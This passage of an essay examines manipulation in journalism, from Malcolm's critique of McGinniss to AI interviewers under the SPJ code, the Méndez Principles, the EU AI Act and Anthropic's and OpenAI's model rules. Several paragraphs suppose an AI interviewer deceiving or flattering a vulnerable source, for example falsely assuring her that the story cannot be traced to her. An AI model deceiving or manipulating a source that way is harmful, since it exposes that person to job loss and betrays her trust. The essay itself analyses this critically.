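Janet Malcolm thought the trouble with journalism went deeper than any particular tactic. In *The Journalist and the Murderer*, first published in the *New Yorker* in 1989, she called what journalists do "morally indefensible" and described the journalist as "a kind of confidence man".

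Her main example was Joe McGinniss, who wrote a book about Jeffrey MacDonald, an army doctor on trial for murdering his pregnant wife and two daughters. McGinniss lived with MacDonald and his lawyers during the trial. After MacDonald was convicted, McGinniss kept writing him friendly, sympathetic letters, although he had come to believe MacDonald was guilty. MacDonald went on helping him until the book, *Fatal Vision*, presented him as a murderer. MacDonald sued, the jury couldn't agree, and McGinniss settled.

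Other writers defended McGinniss in court. The novelist Joseph Wambaugh distinguished a lie from an "untruth" that a writer tells to get at the truth. This is a poor defence, since anyone who thinks highly enough of their own project could use it.

A better reply is that McGinniss was unusual. Few reporters share a house with the person they are writing about, and many sources are experienced at using reporters for their own ends. Patricia Greenspan's view helps explain why this matters. She thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and that those terms vary. A federal prosecutor who texts a legal journalist knows what journalists do with information, whereas McGinniss had told MacDonald in letters for years that he was his friend.

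Malcolm thought that people who talk to a writer come to see the writer as an endlessly forgiving mother, whatever they knew at the start. If she is right, agreeing on terms once isn't enough, because the source may have stopped thinking about them by the time she says something important. The reporter can remind the engineer by taking out his notebook again, or by reading her words back to her before she leaves. An AI notice has the same weakness, because a source who sees it before the first question may no longer have it in mind an hour later, after getting sympathetic replies about her manager.

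Malcolm's criticism applies well to reporters who depend on a source forgetting why the reporter is there, but much less to those who keep reminding her. Reporters who give these reminders may learn less from her, which gives others a reason not to do it.

### Pressing the powerful and protecting the vulnerable

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which Irving, an FBI interrogator, has to find a bomb hidden by Tonya, a terrorist. Few people would object if he played on her guilt.

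Baron thinks there is a presumption against manipulation. It doesn't apply in some cases, as when a player misdirects an opponent in a game. In others, something more important outweighs it, but there is still a reason to prefer an honest method if one would work. In 2014, SPJ similarly advised journalists to avoid undercover reporting unless open methods won't produce "information vital to the public". The payroll failure left thousands of people unpaid, so the public has a real interest in the story. But the reporter has the form, other people to ask and a source who is willing to discuss terms, so he doesn't need to trick her.

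The same code says that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than people who seek power, influence or attention, and it calls for heightened sensitivity with inexperienced sources. These distinctions are reasonable because a minister chose a public role, has a press office, and makes decisions for people who can't question the minister themselves. The engineer has no press office, and one careless answer could harm her more than a bad interview would harm the minister.

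Greenspan adds, in the reporter's favor, that people in a weak position sometimes have no open way to get what they need. Reporters can't compel officials to answer. Bluffing a minister who has hidden a report is therefore easier to defend than using the same bluff on the engineer.

Power is a matter of degree. The engineer's manager has power over her, but perhaps none over the executive who set the deadline, and the company may be looking for someone to blame. A powerful person whose career is ending may also be desperate, and desperation can make them vulnerable. More importantly, a reporter can press people without deceiving them. He can refuse to accept an evasive answer from the manager, ask again, produce the launch form, and report that the manager refused to answer. If the reporter lies about what the form shows, the manager may build a false explanation around the lie, and will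 have a legitimate complaint.

In its 2026 draft of a new ethics code, SPJ's drafting committee replaced the instruction to "Give voice to the voiceless" with one to counter the unfair marginalisation of people with less power. As committee member Eric Deggans explained in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), the problem is often that news outlets don't pay attention to these people's voices. Respecting the engineer's voice includes accepting that she may decide not to speak.

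### Journalists' and interviewers' codes

SPJ members approved the revised code in early October 2026, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revisions cover subjects including artificial intelligence, verification and openness about sources. The code keeps its four principles of seeking truth, minimising harm, acting independently and being accountable.

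The committee left the term "AI" out of its draft so that the code wouldn't date quickly. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't forbid journalists to use AI for researching, outlining or writing articles, although some unions and newsrooms want limits. The draft makes journalists "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools". On a natural reading, the reporter is responsible if his agent lies to the engineer by telling her that she won't get in trouble.

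That principle determines who is to blame afterwards, but not whether he should send an agent to a frightened source or what the agent may promise her. The code is also voluntary, and SPJ doesn't use it to decide who counts as a journalist, so the operators of a site like Acutus could ignore it. Most major news organisations have their own codes, as the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) points out. Those can matter more in practice because an editor can discipline a reporter who breaks them.

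The Méndez Principles are guidance for police and intelligence interviewers. A group of experts completed them in 2021 and named them after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture. The principles aren't legally binding in themselves. They favour rapport over coercion and call on interviewers to protect legal rights, such as access to a lawyer, and to pay attention to whatever makes a particular person vulnerable.

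The principles were written before ChatGPT, on the assumption that the interviewer would be a trained human. A police force that wanted to use a model to question suspects would have to decide for itself whether software can detect that someone is ill, confused or too frightened to understand their rights. The principles do not cover journalism, though their advice on vulnerability would suit reporters well.

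### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these sets of rules that carries fines. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

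If an AI interviewer tells the engineer that nobody can trace the story to her, and she believes it and loses her job, that could well meet every condition. Flattering the consultant into a longer answer almost certainly wouldn't, because it does no significant harm. The Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a developer can't avoid the ban just by saying the result was unintended. But it is unclear how a regulator would prove that a friendly conversation, rather than the engineer's own wish to speak out, led to her decision.

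A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary employee's fear of her manager.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for talking to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, at the latest when the first interaction begins. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. It exempts systems that a reasonably observant person would obviously recognise as AI, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. The second exemption could cover undercover police personas in Europe.

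The notice only has to tell the engineer that she is talking to a machine, not who is using it, such as a newspaper or her employer. EU data protection law generally does require anyone who collects personal data to say who they are and why they want it, but member countries can make exemptions for journalism.

### What the developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats reluctance to reveal how one is influencing somebody as a warning sign, which is close to the question about explaining a tactic aloud. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely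 asks. Claude should also refuse to help collect users' data illegally.

It is hard for an AI interviewer to decide whether the engineer counts as a user. The constitution distinguishes the people Claude works for, including users, from others it deals with on their behalf. If she types into an interview page on the newspaper's website, she looks like a user, and the newspaper may not turn Claude against her basic interests. If Claude emails her for the reporter, she is an outsider. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards her, but it isn't there to represent her interests. It would have to decide for itself whether being considerate includes warning her that only four people knew about the tests.

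OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI. It instructs models not to lie to users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda, and discourages models from pretending to be human.

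An interviewer's agenda belongs to the newspaper, though, so the rule about a model's own agenda doesn't clearly cover it. The detailed advice on privacy has a similar gap, because it is mainly about users who ask a model for private information about somebody else, such as a home address. An AI interviewer gets the information from the person herself, who may be willing to give it until she learns where it is going.

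Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which doesn't guarantee that they will. Neither document applies to other developers' downloadable models, such as the ones in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.
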